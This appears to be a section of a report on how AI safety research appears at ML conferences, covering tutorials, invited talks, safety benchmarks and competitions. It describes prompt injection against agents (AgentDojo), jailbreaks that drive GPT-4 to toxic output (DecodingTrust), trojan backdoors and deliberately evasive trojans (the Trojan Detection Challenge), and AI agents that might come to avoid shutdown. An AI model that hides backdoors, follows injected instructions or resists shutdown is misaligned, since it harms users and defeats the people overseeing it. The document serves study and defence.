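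Workshops also covered explainable AI (XAI), a common name for the older work on explaining predictions. Suraj Srinivas and five others organized one called XAI in Action at NeurIPS 2023. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces a position paper at ICML 2026 back to that workshop. An interpretability paper by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak was selected as a spotlight in ICML's main track, an honour for the top 2.2% of submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). It presents a fast interpretability method for the architecture that language models usually use.

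The older and newer communities also both worry about explanations that look better than they are. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), written for a week-long mathematics meeting, warned that even an untrained model can produce visually compelling but uninformative explanations.

NeurIPS 2026 lists four workshops with a form of "interpret" in their titles, but none called Mechanistic Interpretability. Interpretability as a Science, Interpreting Agent Behavior and XAI4Science will be in Sydney, and Interpretability for Discovery will be in Atlanta. According to XAI4Science (2025), researchers at the National University of Singapore helped organize another workshop titled XAI4Science for January 2026. Interpreting Agent Behavior applies the human-centred approach of the older workshops to AI agents.

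The best evidence of mixing comes from Interpretability as a Science, though the mixing is mostly among authors. The workshop's organizers include Dhanya Sridhar, who works on causal inference, and Hal Daumé, a language-processing researcher, but none of them had helped organize a mechanistic interpretability workshop. Of the 49 papers listed (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), six have an author who had organized one (Geva, Fazl Barez, Martin Wattenberg or Stefan Heimersheim). Another paper is co-written by Dennis Wei, who helped organize the 2020 Human Interpretability workshop, and another by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher who helped run Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS in 2016.

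Interpretability for Discovery connects interpretability with the natural sciences. Its team includes Yonatan Belinkov, a longtime organizer of BlackboxNLP, and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who co-organized a workshop on cognition in neural networks that overlapped with the mechanistic interpretability workshop in San Diego. *Interpretability for Discovery* (Bai, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also has the neuroscientist Florian Engert and the particle physicist Markus Klute among its authors. The organizers want to find new knowledge inside trained models, which is close to what Kim, Wilson and Herlands hoped to do with crime data ten years earlier.

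## Tutorials and invited talks on safety

About 600 people attended the mechanistic interpretability workshop in San Diego, choosing it over more than two dozen others held the same day. Safety researchers can better reach people who would never make that choice through invited talks, which are addressed to the whole conference, and tutorials, which are meant to teach people from outside the subject.

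### How conferences choose

Organizers choose invited speakers without taking applications. ICLR (2025) selected its speakers to cover a range of topics in core machine learning and its applications. A safety researcher competes with theorists, roboticists and biologists for about six places a year, and organizers who already have one safety speaker have a reason not to invite a second.

The community has more say in tutorials. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials*, Vernade and White (2026) say they invited three tutorials themselves, then asked the ICML community what else it wanted to learn. They condensed 118 suggestions into six topics, including "Safety, machine unlearning, watermarking, and fingerprinting." Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, while watermarks and fingerprints help people trace a text or a model to its source. Both chairs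 read all 52 proposals submitted in response to the call and accepted seven (13%), a lower rate than for ICML workshops.

One of the seven is about unlearning, which fits the safety topic, and two are about proving theorems. It isn't clear how much of the demand was for safety, because unlearning is also a way to protect privacy and the chairs had grouped the subjects.

NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) asks for two and a half hours of material that a PhD student from another area can follow. Presenters must give a balanced overview of the field, including its open problems, and may not focus narrowly on their own results. Tutorial speakers have to explain the premises of alignment research, which speakers at an alignment workshop can assume the audience accepts. NeurIPS also discourages topics that substantially overlap with a tutorial from the past two years at NeurIPS, ICML or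 a closely related conference. This rule leaves room for new subjects, but it may also limit alignment to one general tutorial every two or three years, however quickly the research changes.

NeurIPS has added an Education Track for 2026, with a full day of teaching in Sydney on 7 December. Its call mentioned alignment techniques. Presenters can teach ideas they did not invent, and NeurIPS will put their notebooks, demos and videos in an open repository.

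### Safety on the official programmes

The table below counts a tutorial or talk as safety-related if its title or official description is mainly about preventing harm from AI systems, in any of the five senses described at the start. ICML (2026) announced its speakers before their talk titles, so those two entries are based on the conference's description of the speakers' research.

| Date | Conference | Format | Title and presenters | Main sense of safety |
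|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | NeurIPS | Tutorial | Adversarial Robustness: Theory and Practice (Zico Kolter, Aleksander Mądry) | Robustness |
| 24 April 2025 | ICLR | Invited talk | Building Safe and Robust AI Systems (Kolter) | Security |
| 25 April 2025 | ICLR | Invited talk | Towards Building Safe and Secure AI (Dawn Song) | Security |
| 2 December 2025 | NeurIPS, San Diego | Tutorial | Human-AI Alignment (Hua Shen and others) | Alignment |
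| 2 December 2025 | NeurIPS, Mexico City | Tutorial | Science of Trustworthy Generative Foundation Models | Reliability |
| 3 December 2025 | NeurIPS, San Diego | Invited talk | Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI? (Zeynep Tufekci) | Social harm |
| 6 July 2026 | ICML | Tutorial | Calibration: From Predictions to Decisions, Collaboration, and Alignment (Aaron Roth, Natalie Collina) | Reliability |
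| 6 July 2026 | ICML | Tutorial | Unlearning Data at Scale | Privacy and security |
| July 2026 | ICML | Invited talk | Verena Rieser | Alignment |
| July 2026 | ICML | Invited talk | Arvind Narayanan | Social harm |

The table is incomplete for the years before 2025, so the gap between 2018 and 2025 doesn't mean there were no safety tutorials or invited talks. For example, it leaves out a 2017 ICML tutorial on interpretability, which would belong here if all work on explaining models counts as safety.

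Several other invited talks touch on safety but are mainly about something else. ICLR's *InvitedTalks 2025* (2025) includes a lecture by Song-Chun Zhu, mostly about a simulated child who learns from her surroundings. He planned to end it with morality and social norms as "a solution to AGI safety." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) Tim Rocktäschel, another invited speaker that year, listed automated red teaming among the practical results of self-improving systems.

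NeurIPS 2025 hosted a tutorial in Mexico City on choosing a model's settings with statistical guarantees. If a developer tries 20 unsafe settings, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the developer needs a stricter test for each. The tutorial taught corrections of this kind, which its presenters intended for safety and other uses.

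### Adversarial robustness, 2018

Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon, and Mądry, of MIT, gave their tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, in Montreal, when most people in the field worked on making models more accurate. They questioned what the well-known steep fall in errors on the ImageNet image-recognition test meant. Researchers usually measure a model by its error rate on test data, but in use the inputs come from a different distribution, and an attacker can choose them.

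The alternative is to judge a model by its worst case, which means building the attacker's search for the most damaging small change into training itself:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The outer part is ordinary training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ. The inner search makes the problem hard. Gu (2021), in *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, course slides based on the tutorial, lists three ways to do the search: local search, combinatorial optimization and convex relaxation.

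Suppose a classifier scores the correct label for an image 1.0 above the next-highest label, and the worst allowed change to the image would cut this margin to 0.3. The classifier is safe on this image because the margin stays positive. Local search tries promising changes and might get the margin down to 0.5, which isn't an attack but doesn't rule out that a better search would find one. Convex relaxation replaces the network with a simpler approximation that covers everything the network could do. It might prove only that the margin can't fall below −0.1, which doesn't prove safety because a negative margin would be a mistake. Combinatorial optimization finds the exact answer, 0.3, but takes far too long for large networks. A developer with a large network may therefore be unable to find an attack or prove that none exists.

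According to NeurIPS's *Adversarial Robustness*, the presenters emphasized methods that give formal guarantees and did not want to treat robustness "solely as a security question." The reliability workshops had taken a similar approach.

Packt Hub (2018), a technology publisher's blog, covered the tutorial the next day, but the tutorial's use in teaching is better evidence of how people received it. Gu was still basing lectures on it in 2021. MIT lecture notes also recommend its website as further reading, though this is weaker evidence because the notes come from Mądry's own course.

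Kolter later spoke about the robustness of language models at SoLaR, and in April 2025 he gave the first invited talk at ICLR. By then he also chaired the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. He was still concerned with attackers, but they now aimed to manipulate a language model into breaking its developer's rules rather than to make a classifier mislabel a picture. He planned to cover defences against jailbreaks, ways to build safety into a model's initial training, and ways to stop others from copying a model's abilities by training on its output. Song spoke the next day about the risks of AI agents, including their misuse in cyberattacks, and proposed basing AI policy more firmly on scientific evidence. ICLR provided overflow rooms for both talks.

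### Human-AI alignment, 2025

The alignment tutorial in San Diego covered much more of the safety field in one morning. NeurIPS's *Human-AI Alignment* (2025) divides it into foundations (preferences, values and morals), methods for specifying what a system should do, evaluation and oversight in practice, and "AI Safety & Extreme Risks." Shen introduced value alignment and the role of people in training AI. Mitchell Gordon discussed whose values to use, which is also the subject of the pluralistic alignment workshops, and Adam Kalai covered evaluation and oversight. Yoshua Bengio gave the last lecture, "A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI," before a panel discussion.

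Bengio argues that an AI system trained to achieve goals in the world may acquire goals nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. He proposes building a system that only explains observations and estimates how likely statements are to be true, much as an idealized scientist would. It could serve as a guard on a more agent-like system. Before the agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

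The guard has to consider more than its favourite explanation. Imagine that it gives 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 30%. Its estimate should be:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1%

If the limit is 1%, the guard blocks the action. A guard that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

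One obvious objection is that the estimates need to be good in situations unlike anything in the training data, where the calibration methods taught at reliability workshops are weakest. Another is that a company could turn the scientist into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and then taking it, so the proposal might give developers a safer design but wouldn't by itself make them use it.

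The order of the lectures probably mattered as much as their content. Someone who came to learn about training models on human preferences could follow the first three without believing anything about catastrophe, and would then still be there for Bengio's lecture. By contrast, the organizers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop had to attract people to a safety event before they could make a similar case. The 2026 rules allow three main speakers, so a team like this would have to move one of its four lecturers to the panel.

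There is no attendance figure for the tutorial, which was held in Exhibit Hall F at NeurIPS, and attendance alone wouldn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The presenters put the recordings and all the slides online, so people who weren't there can still take it.

### "The wrong nightmares"

The next day Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, told a much larger audience that the debate about AGI was distracting people. Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) reports an audience of nearly 10,000, which would be more than a third of that year's registrants and about 16 times the attendance of the interpretability workshop. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because it comes from her own lab, which also dates the talk a day earlier than the conference did.

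In the abstract of her NeurIPS talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci argues that optimists and pessimists both mistakenly treat AGI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment. She thinks it is as wrong to see generative AI as a dim human slowly getting smarter as it was to see the car as a horseless carriage. In her view, the danger is that generative AI makes things that are already possible cheap, fast and plentiful. Societies rely on difficulty to sort and verify, and "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" can remove that difficulty long before anyone builds AGI, if anyone ever does.

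Job applications show how this could work. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants really want the job and all 20 write a tailored letter, as do 8 of the other 80. An applicant who sends a tailored letter then has a 20 in 28, or 71%, chance of being serious. Once a chatbot writes tailored letters for everyone, that chance falls back to 20%, and the employer learns nothing from the letter. Conferences have the same problem with papers, because a fluent manuscript with a full list of references used to be decent evidence that someone had done some work.

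Her historical example is less convincing, though her argument about signals doesn't depend on it. She blames the upheaval that followed the printing press for religious wars that killed a larger share of people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. Whether that is true depends on which countries and deaths one counts, and on how much of the blame belongs to printing rather than to kings and churches.

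The argument also isn't evidence against existential risk. Good-enough AI can cause harm first without making later harm from more capable AI any less likely. The AI and Society Lab at Princeton, Tufekci's research group, grants that many of the risks people attribute to powerful AI deserve attention. The disagreement is about whether generative AI leads to systems that people can't control. Cars replaced carriages even though they weren't horseless carriages, and a machine can likewise outperform a person without thinking like one.

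*Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, published in Ingram's newsletter the following year, took up Tufekci's distinction, so her talk reached readers outside the conference. But only attendees could watch the recording. Her audience on the day was larger than Bengio's, though anyone can now look up his lecture.

### How many talks is that?

Four complete lineups of invited speakers show roughly what share of the talks were about safety. The last column counts only technical work on alignment, robustness or security, and excludes social harm.

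| Conference | Invited talks | Safety-related | Technical safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 3 |

Five of 24 talks is 21%, close to the share of recent workshops with a safety-related word in their titles. Including Pascale Fung, since ICML lists ethical AI among her specialties, would raise it to 25%. Even if these 24 talks were a random sample of organizers' choices, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 40%.

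The lineups don't show a steady rise either. NeurIPS (2025) gave its other five places to subjects such as continual learning, cognition and the theory of deep networks. ICLR went from two safety talks to none. ICLR (2026) invited speakers on black hole imaging, infant learning and assistive robots. Percy Liang, who had helped organize the first reliability workshop ten years earlier, spoke about developing AI models in the open. Max Welling's talk had no published abstract. The drop at ICLR is weak evidence of a decline, because two safety talks placed at random among its 12 places over the two years would fall in the same year 45% of the time.

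Safety is about as common a topic in tutorials as in invited talks. Three of the 16 tutorials (ten at ICML 2026 and six in Mexico City) are safety-related on the broad definition, or 19%. But 15 months of programmes are too few to tell whether safety talks became more frequent after ChatGPT, and a single invitation changes a conference's share by 17 percentage points. NeurIPS 2026 will have 13 invited speakers, so one invitation will affect its share a little less.

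The contrast between the two NeurIPS tutorials is more suggestive, though it rests on only two cases. In 2018 the presenters taught robustness as a technical problem, and in 2025 a tutorial had a part on extreme risks. None of the 24 invited talks was mainly a case for taking human extinction seriously. Tufekci came closest to the subject, but she raised it to argue that people should worry about something else.

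## Safety evaluations in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track

The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track published 460 papers in 2024. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Papers related to safety won top awards in the track in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but critics doubt that many safety benchmarks measure safety.

### Why NeurIPS created the track

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They attribute this partly to reviewing guidelines that suited algorithms but not data. For example, main-track reviewers don't see authors' names, but a dataset is often hosted on a website that shows who made it. Reviewers of a dataset also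 need to know how it was collected, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available. Researchers also had little reason to build better benchmarks, because a record score on one of a few popular ones helped them get a paper accepted.

In 2021 the track was partly separate from the main conference, with two deadlines, a symposium and, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, its own volume of proceedings. NeurIPS then cut the deadlines to one, mixed the track's posters with those of the main track, and put its papers in the main proceedings with a label (NeurIPS, 2022). A benchmark paper in the track therefore counts on a CV as a formal NeurIPS publication, unlike most workshop papers.

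### What reviewers look for

Reviewers in both tracks judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, but they interpret these criteria differently in this track. For a benchmark, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to assess how the authors chose the tasks and test items, whether another team could rerun the test, and whether the benchmark changes how people measure progress. They should also consider saturation, when models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Exposing a flaw in an existing benchmark counts as original, and authors don't need to beat previous results.

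The track suits safety evaluation, where the contribution is often a set of test cases, a scoring rule and a comparison of models. One example is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in the track in 2024. AgentDojo gives AI agents 97 tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, and includes 629 security tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. A program checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker asked. Both checks are necessary because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but be useless to the user. Other researchers can use the test cases to find out whether a new defence works, though a main-track reviewer looking for a new learning algorithm wouldn't find one in them.

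Two papers on how language models behave were recognized in different tracks at the 2023 awards. Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler method for training language models on human preferences, was a runner-up in the main track. DecodingTrust, a set of tests for language models, won in Datasets and Benchmarks. When a paper has both a new method and a new evaluation, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to choose a track by the paper's main contribution and doesn't let them switch afterwards.

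### How the track grew

The table combines the track's official counts for 2021 (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*) and 2022 with figures from the fact sheets of NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024). The main-track rates for 2021 and 2022 come from Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2023 statistics*, an unofficial compilation.

| Year | Submitted to the track | Accepted | Track acceptance rate | Main-track acceptance rate |
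|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |

The 2023 fact sheet lists the previous year's submissions as 487, which would lower the 2022 acceptance rate to 33.5%. By either count, submissions were flat or slightly down in 2022, then roughly doubled in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they rose by only 10%, to 1,995. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) doesn't give the number accepted, but at the 2024 acceptance rate it would be about 500.

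The fall in the acceptance rate was partly deliberate. From 2024 the chairs brought the track's standards closer to those of the main track, and in 2025 the two tracks recruited reviewers together. By 2024 the track accounted for about a tenth of the papers NeurIPS accepted.

### Stricter rules, and a new name

In 2024 NeurIPS only encouraged authors to describe their data in Croissant, a machine-readable format. For 2025, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, made it compulsory. Authors also had to put new datasets on a public repository such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, or on their own long-lasting site. Software could then check links and licences, which spared reviewers some work and made datasets less likely to disappear after publication.

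Most authors complied, and NeurIPS reported that more than 80% of accepted papers used one of four large platforms, though 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information. Very few authors filled in the optional "responsible AI" fields, which cover how they collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) also made those fields compulsory for 2026.

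LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, won one of the track's two awards in 2022. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022), the chairs noted that it came with scores for detecting pornographic and toxic content. A year later, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the dataset included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and its creators took it offline. Requiring authors to describe sensitive content on a form doesn't ensure that they find such images, but it gives them more reason to look.

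NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and widened its scope to treat evaluation itself as a subject of research. The organizers named auditing and red teaming among the methods they wanted, and invited negative results and papers that test other people's benchmarks. NeurIPS (2026) also made submissions anonymous to reviewers by default, and authors can opt out only if they can't anonymize their dataset.

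Safety researchers have more trouble than most sharing their data openly, because it may be dangerous or lose its value once developers have trained on it. The 2026 rules let authors restrict access when the public good requires it, provided that a large section of the public can still apply and get a quick answer. Authors may also keep some test questions private, but the public part has to be their main contribution. A set of detailed questions about making pathogens would therefore be hard to publish in the track if only a few vetted laboratories could see it.

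### Three award-winning papers

DecodingTrust won the 2023 award for benchmarks. Boxin Wang and 18 co-authors, including Dan Hendrycks and Dawn Song of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. To test for stereotypes, for example, they asked the models whether they agreed with statements that paired each of 16 stereotypes with each of 24 demographic groups. They then repeated the test with instructions designed to make the models misbehave.

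GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The researchers suggested that this was because GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more precisely. Both models had a "toxicity probability" below 32% on ordinary prompts, but adversarial instructions raised it to almost 100%.

The scoring rule makes the lower figure sound worse than it was. The researchers generated 25 replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as toxic if at least one reply was. If each reply has an independent 1.5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

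1 − 0.985²⁵ ≈ 31%

A user who reads one reply should care about different numbers than a company that serves millions. The models dated from March 2023, so the scores are out of date. The prompts are also public and fixed, so later developers could train a model to handle them without making it safer against new attacks.

PRISM, which won the track's best paper award in 2024, is a dataset for studying whose preferences AI systems should follow. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and values, then had them talk to 21 language models and score the replies. This produced 8,011 conversations, some of them deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Because each score is linked to a person, researchers can see disagreements that disappear when a developer averages everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed that the choice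 of raters affects which models rank highest.

PRISM sampled many countries but averaged only 20 people in each. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on a question that splits a country evenly, and many countries had fewer participants because the researchers recruited more heavily in Britain and the United States. Participants also came from an online recruitment platform and wrote mostly in English. PRISM can show that people disagree, but not what the typical Kenyan or Chilean wants from a chatbot. It has no maximum score, so it can't saturate in the usual sense, but most people now use newer models than the ones it covers.

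*Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, won the 2025 award for a track paper (NeurIPS, 2025). It studied whether language models give varied answers to open-ended questions. The researchers collected 26,000 such questions from real use and 31,250 human judgments of models' answers, from 25 people per example. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

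The researchers also found that automated judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed. Developers use such judges to train and test models, so this could reinforce the sameness and exclude minority tastes.

The paper by Jiang and colleagues concerns safety only in the broad sense of social harm, though they present homogeneity as a long-term safety risk. People asked for a metaphor about time might often say "river" too, so similar answers aren't harmful in themselves. The harm depends on whether models' answers are less varied than their users' would be, and on whether users' own writing and ideas become more alike as a result.

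### How much of the track is about safety?

NeurIPS's topic breakdowns have no category for safety. The closest category is from 2021, when Vanschoren and Yeung classified about 15% of accepted papers (roughly 26 of 174) under meta-analyses, ethics and explainability. Some of those papers had little to do with safety, and safety papers on language or reinforcement learning may have been in other categories. The 15% figure is therefore a rough estimate of safety's share of papers in the track's first year and a poor estimate for the years since ChatGPT's release.

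The award winners are few enough to classify one by one. Of the six winners between 2022 and 2025, three are mainly about preventing harm from AI systems or aligning them with people. The other three are a Minecraft environment for training agents, a climate dataset, and LAION-5B. The share of safety papers is almost certainly lower among all accepted papers, because award committees favour subjects of wide interest.

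A title search would also miss some of the winners. The broad search used earlier for workshops finds DecodingTrust, through "Trustworthiness", and PRISM, through "Alignment", but not *Artificial Hivemind*. The strict search, for words beginning with "safe", finds none of the three. Anyone could run the same searches on the lists hosted on Hugging Face of the track's 322 papers from 2023 and 460 from 2024, but would probably undercount the safety papers without also reading the abstracts.

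### Does a track paper count for less?

In its early years, the Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted more than a third of submissions, while the main track accepted about a quarter. Reviewers could also see the authors' names, which may have helped well-known laboratories. By 2024 the two tracks' acceptance rates were within half a percentage point of each other, and the 2026 rules removed most of the difference in anonymity between them.

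Track papers have been at least as prominent at the conference as main-track papers. In 2022, 16 of the track's 163 papers (9.8%) were oral presentations, compared with 184 of 2,671 (6.9%) in the main track. NeurIPS gave the track separate awards at the time, but in 2025 it listed the track's winner alongside the three main-track winners.

Reviewers' habits may change more slowly than the track's rules. In a survey of 851 authors after the 2025 decisions, a quarter said that review quality needed improvement, and some complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. The track was meant to avoid that preference. Hiring committees might share it, regardless of the track's acceptance rates.

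The wider scope could also reduce interest in evaluation in the main track. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo won one of the two main-track awards with a paper about scoring rules. They argued that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly in larger language models only because of how researchers score them. If a task needs ten correct digits and earns no credit for nine, a model that gets each digit right half the time succeeds on about 0.1% of attempts. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time succeeds on 11%, and one at 95% succeeds on 60%. The score seems to jump even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

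Safety researchers need to know which sudden jumps in ability are real, because a dangerous ability that appears without warning is harder to prepare for. Schaeffer and Koyejo also co-wrote DecodingTrust, so they won awards in both tracks that year. Under the 2026 rules, their main-track paper would probably belong in Evaluations and Datasets. If similar papers move there, the track will gain prestige, but main-track reviewers will see fewer of them.

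### Do the benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing* and *BetterBench* question whether many benchmarks are valid, meaning that their scores reflect what they claim to measure. The muckrAIkers podcast recommended both papers after the conference in its episode *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped*.

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely it correlated with their results on safety benchmarks. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Hendrycks, who co-authored DecodingTrust, also co-authored this paper.

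A benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate closely with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous medical errors, patients benefit whatever the cause. The objection is strongest when people use such scores to decide where safety research is needed, because ordinary progress will probably raise them anyway. DecodingTrust's jailbreak result shows the opposite pattern, since the more capable model did worse.

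*BetterBench* (Reuel et al.) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks' creators hadn't reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and others couldn't easily reproduce their results. These gaps matter for safety tests, which are often small. If one model complies with 10 of 200 harmful requests and another with 20, the second looks twice as dangerous, but two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time by chance.

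The track's rules on openness make benchmarks easier to check, but public test sets are also easier to memorize, which inflates model scores. A model that would get 60% of new questions right scores 72% on a 1,000-question test if it has memorized 300 of the answers.

Reviewers don't always catch these weaknesses. The 2025 chairs observed that datasets tend to get higher and more closely grouped scores than algorithms because they are less likely to be "technically incorrect", and that a dataset's merit is partly subjective. They asked senior area chairs to rank their papers and explain the merits of any with below-average scores. In a survey answered by 155 reviewers, about 6% of the track's total, 11% said they hadn't inspected the datasets directly. Those who skipped the survey may have been less diligent. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* examined datasets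 published in the track and found that their origins were often unclear.

The track also publishes papers that criticize benchmarks, including *Safetywashing* and *BetterBench* in 2024, and reviewers now have instructions to welcome such papers. The incentive to build something new is still strong, though. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets, which left at most 16% for work that only re-examined existing ones or improved evaluation methods. If the 2026 change of scope works, the share of such work should grow.

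## Competitions, paper prizes and sponsorship

Competition organizers keep the answers secret until a deadline to prevent the memorization that inflates scores on public benchmarks, and they often pay the winners. Several NeurIPS competitions since 2017 have applied this format to safety problems. In 2022, one safety workshop offered $100,000 in prizes for papers. Much of the money that year came from donors who wanted to reduce existential risk. The money may have brought new people to the subject or changed what researchers worked on, but it may also have rewarded work that would have happened anyway.

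### How a conference competition works

Organizers send the conference's competition chairs a proposal that sets out the task, the data and the scoring. If the chairs accept it, the organizers release training data and open a server where teams upload their answers. Only the organizers have the correct labels for the test data, so teams cannot train on them.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, which NeurIPS hosted in 2022 and 2023, followed this pattern. In a trojan attack, a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, makes a network give an answer that the attacker chose. The main track's page on the competition platform CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), lists a validation phase from 19 July and a test phase from 17 October. During validation, a team could submit predictions five times a day and see how it ranked. Over 90 days that allows 450 attempts, enough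 to climb the leaderboard by luck or by fitting quirks of the validation data, so the organizers used a separate test set for the final ranking.

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) barred teams from training extra networks, which would have favoured those with more computing power. Student teams that couldn't otherwise take part could apply for $100 in computing credits. The rules also barred teams from exploiting accidental differences between trojaned and clean files, such as a counter left over from training, because a detector built on that counter would have scored well in the competition but been useless elsewhere.

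After the deadline, the organizers checked the leading teams' code and models before paying out prize money. NeurIPS gives each competition several hours for its own workshop, and the organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge used theirs to announce the winners and explain the winning methods. First-place teams could also co-author the published report.

### Detecting trojans in image classifiers

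*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition. The organizers trained 8,000 small networks that recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs or objects in photographs. The main detection track used 3,000 of these, split equally between training, validation and testing, and half of the 3,000 were trojaned. Teams received the networks and the training labels but none of the triggers. The organizers had trained the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones, to make them hard for existing detectors to identify.

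They scored detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. The detector orders eight of the pairs correctly, and its only mistake is to rate the clean network at 0.6 above the trojaned one at 0.4:

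AUROC = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

Guessing at random gives about 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

In two further tracks, teams had to work out what a trojan did. In one, they predicted the answer the attacker had chosen. In the other, they predicted where the trigger would appear in an image, and the organizers scored them by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two covered. Equal-sized regions that overlap by half score one third. In the evasive track, teams built their own trojaned networks and tried to hide them from the organizers' detectors. The final round tested detectors on trojans made with one of the best evasive methods.

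| Track | Measure | Best existing method | Winning entry | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% | $10,000 |
| Attacker's chosen answer | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% | $5,000 |
| Location of the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% | $5,000 |
| Evasive trojans | Detectors' highest AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% | $5,000 |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% | $3,000 |

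According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022), $45,500 of the $50,000 in prize money was for teams that placed first, second or third. Most of the rest was for special awards of $500 each, including one for the best method that needed fewer than 50 training networks.

The test set in the detection track had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The winner's score corresponds to about 50 misordered pairs, compared with about 100 for the runner-up, whose prize was half as large. A difference that small is weak evidence of which method would work better on other networks.

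A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a detector would be useful for scanning a public model library. Half of the competition's networks were trojaned, and the share in a public library is presumably much lower. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 99% of trojans but wrongly flags 1% of clean models, only about 9% of the models it flags will be trojaned.

The winning team in the detection track came from Exness, an online brokerage. It computed simple summary statistics for the numbers in each layer of a network and trained a simple model on them to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The organizers were surprised that this worked, and took it as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on a network. That is encouraging for defenders, but the team had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, made by the same people and in the same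 way as the test networks. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has no such set of examples. Most winning teams also used different methods for different kinds of network, so they did not produce a single detector for all of them.

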